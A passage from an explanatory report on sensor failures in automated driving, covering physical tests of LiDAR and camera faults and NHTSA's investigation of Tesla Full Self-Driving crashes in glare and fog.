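| LiDAR turned | Changed angle | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | Powerful torch | 92% |

The percentages show how often a failure found in simulation also happened on the real car. They are not the probability that a car with the fault will fail, since Tian and colleagues selected only cases that had already gone wrong in simulation. The strong-light result confirms that one light source can cause a car with both a camera and a LiDAR to fail. The physical tests did not include strong light on one sensor at a time, so they do not show how much worse the joint fault was than a fault in one sensor.

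### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, depends on cameras to detect the road ahead. The driver must supervise it and so acts as its backup channel. Tesla began removing radar from the system in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is investigating whether this software works well enough.

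NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it was reviewing nine crashes, in which one person was killed and one injured, according to the closing document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On 18 March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

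NHTSA reports that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

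The claim that these failures amount to a safety defect is still an allegation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA still uses the term "alleged defect" and announces neither a finding nor a recall. It gave Tesla until 12 August to answer and asked for the company's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes. The true number of crashes may be higher, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented Tesla from identifying all such crashes consistently.

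The letter contains a request for records connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show the document's conclusions, and NHTSA has not published a comparison of crash rates with and without radar. NHTSA also does not state in its documents whether FSD uses several networks or Bayesian methods, so the crashes are not evidence for or against Bayesian ensembles.

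A supervising driver may not fail independently of the cameras, because fog and low sun can impair both. Drivers who trust the system may also pay less attention until it warns them, so if the warning comes late, both channels fail at once. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and how Tesla's efforts to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility affected the detection of real hazards.
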